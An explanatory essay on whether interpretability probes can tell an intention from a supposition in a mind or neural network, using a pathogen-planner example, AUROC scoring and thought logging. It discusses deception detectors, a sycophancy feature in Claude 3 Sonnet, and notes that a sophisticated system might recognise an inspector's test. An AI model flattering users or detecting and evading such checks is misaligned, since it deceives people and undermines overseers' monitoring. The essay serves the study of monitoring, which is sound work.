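# Decoding what a mind represents and decoding what it intends, imagines or rejects

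## Concepts, propositions and attitudes

In neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI), decoding means measuring the internal activity of a brain or an artificial neural network to work out what it represents. Researchers can often tell what topic a system is processing. They have had much less practice at telling whether the system believes a claim about that topic, aims to make it true, imagines it for a story or rejects it. Philosophers call these stances propositional attitudes.

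Four minds can all represent the same pathogen while one plans to release it, another writes a thriller in which a character releases it, a third designs a vaccine, and a fourth disputes a claim that a certain attack would work. A decoder that outputs "pathogen" is correct about all four, but it doesn't help anyone find the one planning the release.

### From topic to stance

A concept is a component of thought that stands for a thing or a kind of thing, such as pathogen or bridge. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts "the building blocks of thoughts". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on concepts stresses that thinkers can recombine them. A person who thinks that birds fly can use the same concept of birds to think that birds have feathers. The entry also separates a concept from the knowledge a thinker uses with it. Someone hunting birds and someone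 keeping them as pets may use the same concept but quite different knowledge. A decoder could therefore tell the vaccine designer from the novelist by the surrounding knowledge (laboratory work in one, plot and dialogue in the other) without decoding the attitude of either.

A proposition is what a whole sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses Galileo to show that propositions do not belong to any one language or person. An English speaker who believes that the earth moves believes the same proposition as Galileo, who could have expressed it in Italian.

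A propositional attitude is the stance a mind takes to a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the usual form for reporting one as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition, as in "Yifeng doubts that New York City will exist in four hundred years". Someone else may hope or fear that it will. Philosophers call what such a state is about its content, as distinct from the stance.

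In the pathogen example, let P be the proposition that the pathogen spreads through a city. The planner intends that P, and the novelist imagines it. The vaccine designer supposes it to work out what a vaccine would have to do, and the fourth mind rejects the claim that the attack would bring P about. So the four can share a proposition as well as a concept, and a decoder that recovered only P would not identify which of them is the planner.

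The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates these two shortfalls. Knowing which concepts are active does not fix the proposition. If "kill" and "humans" are both active in an AI system, the system could be representing that it kills humans or that it does not. Propositions can also differ only in how the same concepts are arranged. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that anyone able to think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, and both thoughts contain the same concepts.

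The second gap is between a proposition and the attitude a system takes towards it. Chalmers's example is the negative judgement that Australians are unsuccessful. A system that represents this could hold it as a goal, a belief, a credence (a degree of belief, such as 0.25) or a supposition (something assumed for the sake of an "if ... then" argument). He uses bank loans to show why the difference matters in practice. An AI system that believes that lenders often refuse members of some group has noticed a fact that may help correct the problem, whereas a system that has those refusals as a goal would aim to bring them about.

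A decoder has to recover which attitude goes with which proposition. Decoding concepts and attitudes separately would not help much, because all four minds intend something. The novelist intends to finish the chapter, the vaccine designer intends to stop an outbreak, and the one who argues against the attack intends to win the argument. The report "pathogen: active; intention: active" would be true of all four.

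Some philosophers doubt that AI systems have beliefs or intentions, since these are ordinarily understood as mental states, which only a mind can have. Chalmers avoids this dispute by speaking of generalised propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this thin sense, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal that it be at 70. Philosophers have several competing theories of what makes a state an intention rather than a supposition, but the thin sense is enough to make it meaningful to look for a goal inside a language model.

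### Attitudes in use and attitudes in store

Philosophers distinguish occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which a person holds even when they are inactive. Someone who plans an attack, for example, still has that plan while asleep. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely crosses his mind. He holds the belief occurrently when it does, and only dispositionally the rest of the time.

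In a neural network, Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Dispositional attitudes would be in the weights, the settings that are learned in training and determine how the network responds to any input. Most of the decoding methods below read activations, so they could miss a standing intention entirely if nothing in the current input activates it, while they would keep detecting the thoughts of the novelist, who has the pathogen in mind all day.

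A complete list of a mind's standing attitudes is impossible, even in principle. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes, in a sense, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end, and presumably stores none of these beliefs separately. Chalmers's proposal for thought logging, a system that would record an AI's propositional attitudes over time, faces the same difficulty, so he suggests logging only occurrent attitudes or the most significant ones.

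An attitude can also be active without being conscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes occurrent attitudes as those currently influencing behaviour or other mental states, and allows that a person may be unaware of having them. Other people can sometimes recognise an attitude, especially an embarrassing one, better than the person who has it. A decoder could in principle do the same, so a mind's sincere denial would not prove the decoder wrong.

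### How decoding works

The basic procedure is much the same for brains and for artificial networks. Researchers present many examples of known kinds, say pictures of cats and pictures of other things, and record what happens inside the system each time: brain signals in the one case, activations in the other. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read one property from the recordings. The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each recorded number *a* by a learned weight *w*, adds up the products together with a constant *b*, and treats the sum as a score:

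score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

A high score means "cat" and a low score means "not cat". Finally, the researchers test the probe on recordings they did not use to train it. If it still does well, the recordings carry information about cats.

That last step needs care, as *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) illustrates. The researchers gave 120 messages to a language model called Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and recorded its activations just before it would begin to reply. They trained a linear probe on these activations to predict whether the sender wanted a blunt evaluation or recognition. A probe with many inputs and few training examples can fit random patterns, so the researchers also trained probes on shuffled labels and used those scores to set the level of chance. Because the probe might also be detecting only vocabulary, they trained it on seven pairs of phrasings and tested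 it on an eighth whose wording was not in the training data. Under this test, a classifier based only on the words scored 0.48, which is about chance, while the probe on the activations scored well above chance.

Even then the researchers had to deal with a rival explanation. The messages that asked for an evaluation contained an explicit instruction and the others did not, so the probe might have been detecting the presence of an instruction. The intent in question is also the sender's, not the model's. A model can represent what somebody else wants without wanting it, as the novelist does with a villain.

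The procedure also assumes that somebody knows the right labels, which is easy for pictures of cats but harder for goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals, whose drives can be guessed fairly safely because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover many cases. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. In a pure conversation, a model's only actions are its utterances, so if it asserts one thing and later contradicts it, no independent behaviour shows which of the two it believed. The paper suggests that models which act, such as software agents, may be easier to study, because what they do can conflict with what they say. Chalmers similarly thinks that probing suits belief-like states, but he does not see how to extend it to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

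Even if the labels are good and the probe works on new cases, it has found only a correlation, and the network may not use the information. Researchers can test this with an intervention, also called steering, in which they change the internal state and see what changes downstream. Chalmers describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and then trained probes to read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they altered the activations so that the probe's reading for one square changed from black to white, the network began to make moves that suited a white piece there. This is much stronger evidence that the network was using a model of the board than the probe alone could give.

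Interventions also help to interpret features. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that responds to one recognisable thing, and researchers can find millions of them without deciding in advance what to look for. A well-known feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But a feature need not be a concept. Another feature in the same model is active when the model is being sycophantic, and as Chalmers remarks, it is possible to flatter people without having the concept of sycophancy. Similarly, one feature could respond to discussion of deceit and a separate one could respond when the model is deceiving someone, and the label "deception" would fit both.

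Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to the whole approach, arguing that methods which map internal representations onto everyday categories such as belief, desire and intention are too fragile to give the answers people want from them. The difficulty over labels gives their argument some support. Interventions partly answer the objection because they result in a change in behaviour, but someone must still specify which change would show that the altered state was an intention.

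### Scoring a detector

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

A hypothetical detector of attack planning scores minds from 0 to 10. Four planners score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five innocent minds score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. There are 4 × 5 = 20 ways to pair a planner with an innocent mind. The planners on 9 and 8 outscore all five innocent minds, the one on 6 outscores four and the one on 3 outscores three. The planner therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

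To act on the scores, somebody has to choose a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags, and it moves with that choice while the AUROC stays where it is:

| Flag every score of at least | Planners caught | Innocent minds flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 40% |

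Both measures depend heavily on the choice of innocent minds. If all five had been thinking about cooking, a detector that responds only to the concept of a pathogen could reach an AUROC of 1.0. If they had instead been novelists, vaccine designers and people refuting a threat, the same detector might do no better than guessing. A test of attitude decoding therefore needs matched pairs of cases that share a topic and have similar wording but differ in the action or attitude to be detected. Without such pairs, a high AUROC may show only that the detector recognises the topic.

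### A ban on thinking towards weapons

Suppose, as a test of these distinctions, that a law forbade digital minds to think towards weapons. A digital mind is a mind realised in computation, whether or not any exists today. To think towards a weapon is to form an intention to make or use one, or to work out how to carry out that intention. The law would apply before the mind had said or done anything. Of the four minds described at the start, it would forbid only the planner's thinking. It would permit the thinking of the novelist, the vaccine designer and the one who argues that the attack would fail, however much of their day they spent on the pathogen.

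The rule is a thought experiment. The closest published ideas are probably in Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of tentative claims that they say they are not ready to endorse with confidence. They suggest that freedom of thought and freedom of speech would both need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas, much as campaign finance law may restrict how billionaires use their freedom of speech. They also think regulation may have to cover harms that occur entirely within an AI's private thought. Their example is an AI that creates conscious beings within its own mind and abuses them there, which is a different case from weapons.

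They say enforcement could extend to privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they propose using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the hardware, report whether criminal activity was taking place, and then discard its memories of everything else it had seen. That might keep the novelist's drafts from leaking, but it would not protect a novelist whom the inspector had mistaken for a planner. Under a ban on thinking towards weapons, an inspector that could read only concepts would have to report all four minds or none.

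## What makes a state an intention rather than a supposition

To find the planner among the four minds, an inspector would need to know what distinguishes an intention from other attitudes. The planner and the vaccine designer both have a mental state about the pathogen spreading through a city, but the planner intends the spread while the vaccine designer only supposes it. Philosophers have given several accounts of this difference, and on most of them the inspector could not identify the attitude from a snapshot of the state alone.

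### Boxes and roles

Jerry Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner language. *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (Fodor, 1980) describes propositional attitudes as relations between organisms and mental representations. Philosophers often picture these relations as boxes. The planner and the vaccine designer would have the same inner sentence, the planner in an intention box and the vaccine designer in a supposition box. If the boxes were places in the brain or the network, a decoder could tell intention from supposition just by finding the sentence and noting where it was.

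The boxes are shorthand for the roles a sentence can play, and the sentence itself may look the same in every box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sentence is in a thinker's "belief box" when it plays a belief-like role. The thinker must be able to call it up in relevant inferences and rely on it when working out how to get what they want.

Functionalists hold that what makes a state an intention or a supposition is entirely its functional role, meaning what typically causes it and what it causes in reasoning and action. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the standard illustration: someone who desires that P and believes that doing Q will bring about P will, all else equal, do Q. An intention typically results from deliberation and leads to a search for means, and then to action. A supposition leads to conclusions of the form "if P, then Q", after which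 the thinker can drop it. In an example from Chalmers, someone supposes that it is raining and concludes that if it is raining, the match will be cancelled. They don't have to believe that it is raining or do anything about the match.

Supposing and intending can involve much of the same reasoning. Someone designing a vaccine may have to work out how the pathogen would reach the city, just as someone planning an attack would. Both may go through the same steps in the same order and differ only at the end, when the attacker decides to carry them out. This makes it hard for a law meant to apply before anyone has acted to distinguish between them.

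### Direction of fit

In Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man's basket doesn't match his own list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has made a mistake in his record. John Searle and others called this a difference in "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to be brought to fit an intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly divides attitudes broadly into the belief-like and the desire-like.

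Direction of fit partly explains the case of the planner, who does not give up the intention on learning that the city is healthy. It explains the vaccine designer's case less well. A supposition isn't mistaken when it is false, and the person who makes it has no reason to make it true, so it doesn't clearly have either direction of fit. Direction of fit also doesn't separate intending from merely wishing, a difference that Michael Bratman explains by the part intentions play in planning. David Velleman has asked a parallel question about what separates imagining something from believing it.

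Photographs of the two lists would not show which was the shopper's. To tell, someone would have to find out what each man does when his list and the basket disagree, which is again a fact about the list's role.

### The interpretation that makes the best sense

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett began with the whole agent instead of a single inner state. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein call this approach interpretationism. On this view, an agent's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. The agent's internals are not directly relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the appeal of such views with Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points,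 even if nobody knows what is in his head.

The link between attitudes and behaviour can be loose. Two people who believe it will rain may differ over taking an umbrella because one of them likes getting wet. The Encyclopedia also mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and wants to keep that opinion private. A careful planner is in much the same position, so an interpreter would have to know what the planner would do if it were safe, or if the time had come.

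In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, down to the charges of his particles, but nothing about his mind. The physical facts include Karl's history and what he would do in other circumstances. From them, the interpreter must "solve for the rest": Karl's beliefs and desires, and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis was asking how the physical facts could settle the mental ones, not proposing a practical method. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their attitudes.

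Lewis proposed six principles that a solution should more or less satisfy, four of which concern language. The rules that give Karl's sentences their meanings should be finite and reasonably simple (generativity), and his beliefs should be the same whether the interpreter states them in Karl's language or in ours (the triangle principle). Karl should belong to a community with a convention of truthfulness, so that, for example, he wants to avoid calling out "lion" when there is no lion. His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason for secrecy (manifestation).

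The other two principles bear more directly on intention. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires that he ought to have, allowing for his evidence and upbringing. Under the rationalization principle, Karl's attitudes should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to state this with decision theory, in which each option has an expected utility:

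expected utility of an option = sum over outcomes of (credence in the outcome, given the option) × (utility of the outcome)

The interpreter should ascribe to Karl beliefs and desires that make the option he takes at least as good, by this measure, as any other he has.

The same action can fit very different beliefs and desires. Suppose a mind orders laboratory equipment, which lowers its utility by 5. On one interpretation, it has a credence of 0.9 that the equipment will produce a vaccine, which it values at 10, so the order is worth 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. On another, it has a credence of 0.3 that the equipment will produce a weapon, which it values at 30, so the order is worth 0.3 × 30 − 5 = 4. If doing nothing is worth 0, the order is equally rational on both interpretations.

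Charity favours the vaccine, since most interpreters would want that themselves. This protects innocent minds, but also a planner who has carefully behaved like one. A better way to decide is to ask what the mind would do if it learned that the equipment could not produce a vaccine. The order would then be worth −5 on the first interpretation, so the mind should cancel it, but it would still be worth 4 on the second. Lewis's interpreter knows the answer because his data include what Karl would do in other circumstances, but a decoder that reads a brain or a network at one moment lacks such data.

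### The argument from functional role

These accounts suggest an argument that decoding cannot reach attitudes, however good the equipment becomes:

1. Functional role determines which attitude a state is.
2. A decoder reads a system's state at a moment.
3. States that are the same at a moment can play different roles.

If all three are true, the activations a decoder reads do not determine which attitude the system has. Two digital minds could have exactly the same pattern of activations for "the pathogen spreads through the city", but in one the pattern feeds into a part that carries out plans, and in the other into a part that writes fiction. A probe on that pattern must give both minds the same score. Training it on more examples would not help, because the difference lies outside the activations it reads.

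Most of the accounts above support the claim that role determines attitude. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, amended this claim in a way that matters for decoding, arguing that the relevant role is the one a state generally plays in individuals of the same kind. His example is a mass-produced pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. A calculator in that state still has the number in register 17 even if a factory defect prevents the state from doing its usual job there. In the same way, Lewis argued, Karl's state is a desire for fame because of the role such states generally play in beings of Karl's kind.

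An interpretation of a whole kind is therefore a scheme that assigns attitudes to each momentary physical state a member of the kind could be in. Working out the scheme takes a great deal of knowledge about roles, but a decoder built with that knowledge needs only the momentary state, just as an engineer who knows the 58C can read register 17 without pressing any keys. This seems the best reply to the argument because it accepts that role determines attitude and still allows decoding from a momentary state.

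It does require the right kind, however. Lewis admitted that people might turn out to differ so much in their hardware that Karl's kind contains only Karl and versions of him that might have existed. This is less of a problem for language models, because copies of one model share all their weights. But further training changes the weights, so we can't assume that a scheme for the old model still fits the new one. Oddly, a ban on thinking that followed Lewis's view would also forbid intentions that had lost all connection with a mind's actions, because his view still counts them as intentions.

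A simple probe reads a program's state at one moment, but an inspector with full access to the program can save that state, restart the program from it several times and give it different news each time. In the laboratory equipment example, the inspector could tell one copy that the equipment will never produce a vaccine and see whether it cancels the order. Nobody can restart a human brain like this. Chalmers regards this kind of access as a head start for AI interpretability, since researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of the algorithm a system runs and of what it would do under various conditions.

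Restarting also has limits. One could try endless situations, and Chalmers points out that some facts about what a program will eventually do may be beyond any general method, just as the halting problem shows that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. A sophisticated system might also recognise the test. And if a restarted copy forms a plan when given a new opportunity, that shows it was ready to form one, but it may not have had the plan before.

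Whether states that are the same at a moment can play different roles depends on how much the word "state" covers. They can in two systems with different wiring. They can also within one network if the state is a single pattern, such as the one for the pathogen, because other activity determines what the network does with that pattern. But if the state includes everything the network is computing and has stored from the text so far, then the state and the weights together fix the probability of every possible next output. Two runs in the same total state would respond to the same later inputs in the same way, apart from any random choice among likely words. So if the network would go on to act on P in one run and only draw conclusions from it in the other, the total states must already differ.

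The role a state plays can leave a detectable mark. A bank's computer might hold two payment instructions with the same payee and amount, one marked as a draft and the other as approved. The mark means "approved" only because the bank's software checks it before sending money. An auditor who has learned this can read the mark without waiting to see whether the money is sent, and can confirm what the mark means by changing it on a test payment.

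A neural network may not keep its intentions in such a convenient form. The difference between intending and supposing could be spread across thousands of activations and take another shape for every topic. It could also lie in an earlier instruction to write a thriller, and a probe might then learn to recognise the instruction rather than the attitude. The argument from functional role therefore does not prove that decoding an intention is impossible, but it does refute anyone who claims to have found one by reading a pattern without studying how the system uses it.

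### Information and use

Chalmers describes two principles that philosophers use to say what an internal state represents. According to the information principle, a state represents X when it correlates with X under the relevant conditions. For example, certain neurons in the visual system represent edges at a particular angle because they fire when such edges are present. Some theories take the relevant conditions to be those in which the system evolved or learned, and others take them to be the current ones. According to the use principle, a state represents X when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X.

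Chalmers reports that most theorists think neither information nor use is sufficient. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open. In a well-informed mind, a belief that the pathogen is in the city tends to occur when the pathogen is there. But an intention that the pathogen spread comes before it has spread, and usually it doesn't spread. The same is true of a supposition, so correlation with the spread of the pathogen can't distinguish an intention from a supposition. Use can distinguish them, since a system desires P, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring about P if its beliefs were true.

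This explains why Chalmers thinks that probes suit belief-like states. He cites work by Belinda Li and colleagues, who trained a network on descriptions of a miniature world and then trained probes to tell whether a proposition such as "the key is in the chest" was true there. The researchers knew where the key was, but they would have had no such record of what the network was trying to achieve. Jiahai Feng and colleagues went further by building separate probes for names, for countries and for the binding between them, which let them decode the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. This is progress on decoding how concepts combine into propositions, but the decoded propositions all describe the miniature world, and the probes don't separately identify what the network wants or supposes.

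A probe can also compute something that the network does not. Goldstein and Levinstein raise this possibility for the Othello experiment, where a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules during its own training and compute the board state, even if the network had no representation of the board. The interventions on the network were evidence against this. A probe for intention carries the same risk, because it could recover the user's request from the activations and infer what someone making that request is probably trying to do.

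Researchers usually find features with sparse autoencoders, which re-encode a network's activations so that only a few units are active at once, and then try to interpret those units. Chalmers considers sparse autoencoders more promising for discovering unanticipated thoughts because they don't need labels. He allows that a feature could correspond to an attitude, such as the model's uncertainty, but he finds it unclear from the published work whether the method captures goals or probabilities. Even a genuine goal feature would have to be bound to a proposition.

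Causal tracing, by contrast, relies almost entirely on use. In the best-known experiment, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations piece by piece and found that certain ones in a middle layer did much to bring the answer back. Adjusting that layer made the model say that the tower was in Rome and advise people who wanted to see it to fly there. Yet the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, which suggests that the researchers had changed something narrower than a belief. Chalmers suggests that the method might extend to goals through outputs like "My goal is that ...". But that would locate what makes a model say that it has a goal, and a model could say this while speaking as a character.

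### What a thought log would contain

Chalmers illustrates thought logging with a system playing chess. The log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win. Next come the goal of making that move and the move itself. A log in the same style for three of the four minds might look like this, where P is again the proposition that the pathogen spreads through the city:

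| | Planner | Vaccine designer | Novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to P | Goal: P | Suppose: P | Imagine: P |
| Judgement (credence 0.8) | If I take step X, then P | If P, then vaccine V will be needed | If P happens in chapter nine, the ending will work |
| Next goal | I take step X | I make vaccine V | I write chapter nine |

Only the planner's log has P as a goal.

Lewis had suggested a similar format in 1974. Each entry would give a belief or desire, its strength, the time, and a sentence expressing the proposition. He left out intention and supposition because he hoped to analyse every other attitude as a pattern of belief and desire, though he was willing to add any that could not be analysed this way. Chalmers is more willing to admit other attitudes from the start. He also proposes reason logging, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. This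 would be useful in the planner's log, where "I take step X" might be nothing more than "I order some equipment", which is sinister only because of its link back to P.

No such system exists, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Some researchers have trained decoders that use whole sentences to answer questions about activations. Such answers would at least give the entries the right grammatical form.

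### More than one log might fit

W. V. Quine argued that the evidence available to a translator can fit several conflicting translation manuals. A word that speakers use when a rabbit runs past could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Davidson described a similar problem with beliefs in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974). An interpreter cannot begin with detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs and intentions, so they have to work out beliefs and meanings together, and they can compensate for a change to one by changing the other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, there is therefore never a single correct way to determine what somebody means and believes.

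*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies this to thought logging. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint equally well, there may be no single sequence of beliefs and intentions for a log to record. The log's contents would then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that defenders of propositional interpretability must either give up the interpretationist picture or justify stricter constraints.

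Wolfgang Schwarz describes a simplified model in which Lewis found that quite different contents fitted the same observations and behaviour. Lewis's remedy was to require more charity in interpretation, including a rule against attributing to anyone a basic desire for a saucer of mud. McCarthy also finds that Davidson's and Lewis's constraints allow many incompatible descriptions, but argues that a fairly modest set of further principles can resolve the indeterminacy.

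Some disagreements between rival interpretations matter more than others. Someone who intends to release a rabbit and someone who intends to release a collection of undetached rabbit parts will open the same cage, so an inspector need not care which of them it is. The disagreement between the vaccine and the weapon in the earlier example matters more, though a further test settled it. If two interpretations survive every possible test, Lewis says we can either ascribe only the attitudes on which all the best interpretations agree or, more daringly, ascribe every attitude that any of them assigns. The cautious option is clearly better for an inspector, because under the daring one a mind could count as a planner if one of the best interpretations made it a planner, even if another made it a vaccine designer.

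### There may be no separate attitudes to find

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon raised a more radical objection in 1990. They argued that everyday explanations treat beliefs as separate items, so that one belief can cause an action while another that would also have justified it plays no part. They described a small neural network trained to judge sixteen propositions, such as that dogs have fur. The network stored all sixteen across the same connections, and no separate part of it held the belief about dogs. They concluded that if human minds work like that, beliefs as ordinarily understood do not exist.

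Chalmers replies that a system can have propositional attitudes without being built out of them, and that the attitudes would still help explain what it does. This is a persuasive defence of ordinary explanation, but it supports decoding less well, because if an attitude is only a useful summary of a whole system, there might be no particular state to decode. The Othello experiment helps more, because it suggests that at least some active states can be separable even when the stored knowledge behind them is not. Chalmers's survey contains no comparable result for a goal.

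### Contents that depend on the environment

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance looks and behaves exactly like water. People there who say "water" are talking about that substance, even if they are internally identical to people on Earth. If what a thought is about depends on the thinker's surroundings, reading internal states can't fully determine it. One of Chalmers's replies is to give the interpreter facts about the environment as well. Another is to settle for "narrow" content, the part that depends only on what is inside, so that the log would record a belief about "the clear liquid around here".

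Lewis argued similarly about Pierre, who has heard of London only under the name "Londres" and believes that it is pretty. The city Pierre had heard of under that name could have been Bristol, and the belief in his head would have been the same. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on intentionality*, considers Lewis's account the most explicit and well-developed attempt to explain thought from the inside.

The objection affects contents much more than attitudes. A person on Putnam's planet who intends to drink some "water" still has an intention. But content matters to a weapons ban. A mind connected to a real laboratory could be internally identical to one connected to a simulated laboratory, so an inspector would have to find out what the mind's outputs control.

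### Whether AI systems have attitudes at all

Chalmers's generalized attitudes avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds, but they are useful only if we can still predict what a system does from its goals and models together. Chalmers thinks this is a reasonable expectation for AI systems, because acting on one's beliefs to satisfy one's desires is plausibly part of what it is to have beliefs and desires.

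Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires. Software agents that write a plan, carry it out and revise it when a test fails seem to have intentions. But their goals come from a user's prompt, a small change in wording can change what they do, and many start each session with no memory of the last.

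One suggestion is that each session is a different agent. On this view, a session that plays chess wants to win, even if a session of the same model that writes poetry has no interest in winning. We could then still attribute attitudes such as desires and intentions to each session, but an inspector who found no plan in one session would have learned very little about the next.

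## What a concept detector finds

The detectors researchers have built so far are much simpler than the inspector a ban would need. Most look for a topic, or for harm in general, and many get excellent scores. The significance of such a score depends on whether the system uses the information the detector picks up, and on what the detector's trainers labelled as a positive case.

### Information that is present but may be unused

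In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. On their definition, the brain must also use the information for the pattern to represent it, and decoding shows only that the information is there.

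A reasonable argument for the dictum starts from the idea that if the brain stores information in a code, some procedure must be able to read it. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of signals, which is roughly what a single neuron could do with its inputs. So if a linear probe can read the information, the rest of the brain presumably can too. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even simple probes are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between two sets of recordings, whether or not the brain uses it.

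Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, whose workings neuroscientists understand fairly well. It contains columns of cells that respond to edges at particular angles, and a probe can decode from a brain scan which angle a person is looking at. The columns are too small for the scanner to resolve, so the probe can't be reading them directly. It may be relying on slight unevenness in how the scanner samples the columns, large-scale biases in V1's map of the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the image. So a probe may give the right answer about an area for reasons unrelated to how the area works.

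Better accuracy doesn't solve this. In one study, probes for visual motion were 86% accurate in V1 but only 65% accurate in V5/MT, even though V5/MT is specialised for motion. Researchers have also failed to decode face identity from scans of certain macaque brain areas, although single-cell recordings show that those areas represent it strongly. Failing to decode a plan is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

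Behaviour can help show which information a brain uses. When people judged shapes in a scanner, researchers could decode the shape's category from two visual regions. Only one region's decoding depended on whether the person answered correctly, which suggests that the answers drew on that region. Ritchie and colleagues consider this valuable evidence but not proof, because information can correlate with behaviour even if it is in a format that the brain cannot use directly.

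They compare the dictum to a cruder step called reverse inference, which the psychologist Russell Poldrack warned about in 2006. A researcher sees activity in a brain region, recalls that the region was active in earlier studies of fear, and concludes that this person is afraid. The conclusion is weak if many other mental processes also activate the region. Suppose that a pattern appears in 90 of 100 minds planning an attack and in 80 of 100 minds writing a thriller. Of the 170 minds with the pattern, 90 are planning an attack, so a researcher who infers planning from the pattern will be right only 53% of the time.

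### From features to words

The sparse autoencoders that researchers use to find features rewrite a network's activations as a sum:

activations ≈ *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a direction the autoencoder learns, and each *s* is the strength of that direction for the current input. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises using many directions at once, so most strengths are zero for any given input. Researchers then read the texts for which a direction is strongest and name it after what tends to activate it. Anthropic's researchers labelled the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet this way in 2024.

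Anthropic researchers describe a different tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) and apply it to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer of the network reads and updates, and it computes the next word from the final version of the list. The lens translates the activations in earlier versions of the list into words the model is poised to say.

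To build it, the researchers pick a layer and calculate how a tiny change to the numbers there would change the final numbers, both for the current token and for all later ones. Mathematicians call a table of such sensitivities a Jacobian. The researchers average the tables over a thousand prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

To read a new set of activations *h* from that layer, they multiply it by *J* and then use the model's normal procedure for turning final numbers into words:

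word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

*W* contains the model's vectors for the words in its vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the results into proportions that add up to 1. The top-ranked words are the few that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point. Because *J* is an average over many contexts, it picks out words the model is generally ready to produce, not just the next one.

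In one example, the researchers asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the count, but the lens listed "thoughts" and "consciousness", and "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

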